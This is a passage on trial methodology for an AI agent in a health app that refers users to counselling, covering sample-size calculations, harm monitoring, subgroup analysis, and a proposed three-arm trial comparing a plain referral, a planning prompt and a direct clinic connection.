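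n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with the added step, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.02² gives about 3,800 people in each group. For a rise from 40% to 45%, the same calculation gives about 1,500.

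The difference between the rates matters most because the formula squares it. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample size, so making sure people see the message may be cheaper than recruiting more participants.

Trials that randomise whole clinics need more patients than trials that randomise individuals. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, for example because they all face the same unhelpful receptionist, so they provide less information than the same number of patients from different places. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar their results are. With 50 patients per clinic and an ICC of 0.02, the sample nearly doubles.

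### What else to record

An agent can raise completion on average and still harm some users. The most immediate sign is people leaving the conversation. Researchers should record how many stop replying after the added step and whether they come back within a week. They should also record what share of those who leave go on to complete a referral, because someone may close the chat to ring the clinic.

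Researchers should also check for harm directly. They could send users a short message a week later to ask whether they felt pressured, or whether a call from the service caused trouble at home. An independent committee that can stop the trial needs to monitor serious events such as suicide attempts, but most trials would be too small to compare the rates of these events between groups. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,700 people in each group, so finding no significant difference in a smaller trial would be little reassurance.

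The figures to watch at the service are the wait for a first appointment, the share of callers who hang up before anyone answers, and the total number of new patients. The total helps show whether the agent's users are taking other people's places.

Finally, an average can hide differences between groups. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) surveyed 202 adults online who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support. Those with more severe problems were less keen on a chatbot that escalates to crisis help. Adding such a step might therefore bring in people with mild problems but drive away those in most danger. A trial should report completion and drop-out by severity, age, language and whether people already have a provider.

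Suppose an agent's effect differs between two subgroups that each make up half of a trial's participants. If that difference is as large as the overall effect, researchers need about four times as many people to detect it as to detect the overall effect. They should therefore name one or two important comparisons in advance and treat the rest as ideas to test in later studies. If they make 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, they can expect to find one apparent difference by chance.

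### A trial of three ways to refer

The evidence most obviously lacks a trial that compares a plain referral, a planning prompt and a direct connection. A health system could run one if its patient app includes a language-model agent and its own counselling clinic can see new patients within three weeks.

Adults would decide whether to take part when they first open the app. Those who take part would agree to let the app vary how it refers them and to let the clinic tell researchers whether they attended. Anyone who refuses would get the agent's usual service.

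People would enter the trial the first time the agent judges that counselling might help them, unless they already have an appointment. The software would randomly assign them to a group at that moment, before the agent mentions the clinic. It would not randomise anyone in immediate danger, and the agent would instead offer them a live connection to a crisis line. If a participant's risk rises later, they would get the same offer but remain in the analysis.

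All three groups would receive the clinic's name, telephone number and opening hours, and a short description of a first appointment. Two days later, everyone would receive the same message repeating the number, worded so that a person glancing at the phone would not learn what it was for. Only the added step would differ:

| Group | Added step |
|---|---|
| Plain referral | None |
| Planning prompt | The agent asks when and where the user will ring, checks the time against the clinic's hours, turns the answer into an if-then plan and asks the user to confirm it |
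| Direct connection | The agent asks permission to send the clinic the user's name, a safe number and a good time to call, and the clinic rings within one working day |

Users could decline either step without having to explain, and the agent would not ask twice. This keeps persistence out of the comparison.

The main outcome would be attendance at a first appointment within 60 days. Clinic staff who do not know which group each participant is in would search the records in the same way for everyone. Researchers would survey participants at 60 days about care they received elsewhere, then telephone 200 randomly chosen people who did not answer.

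For people with no current provider, the Lifeline figure suggests that about 16% would attend after a plain referral. Under the bias-corrected estimate used for planning, attendance would rise to about 20%. Because the trial makes three comparisons between groups, it should use a stricter significance level of about 1.7% for each. It would then need about 1,930 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, so 2,000 per group, or 6,000 in all, would be sensible. Groups of this size would also be large enough to detect a further rise from 20% to a little over 24% with direct connection. Adding a fourth group that receives both added steps would take another 2,000 people.

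With 500 new participants a month, recruitment would last a year. If attendance in the three groups were 16%, 20% and 25%, the clinic would see 1,220 participants, 260 more than if everyone had received a plain referral, so it would need room for about 22 extra first appointments a month. If the wait grew beyond three weeks, the researchers should pause recruitment to all three groups together, so that no group faces a longer wait than another.

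The researchers would register the outcome and an intention-to-treat analysis before the first person enrolls. They would also count how many people accepted each step, made contact and booked, to see where the rest dropped out. If a new version of the model comes out during the year, the app should switch all three groups to it on the same day.

The health system should also decide beforehand how large a gain would justify the cost. A planning prompt costs almost nothing to send, while direct connection takes staff time. If 60% of the 2,000 people in the direct-connection group accept a call and each call takes ten minutes, staff will spend 200 hours on calls. At the attendance rates above, direct connection would bring in 180 more patients than a plain referral, which is a little over an hour of staff time per additional patient.
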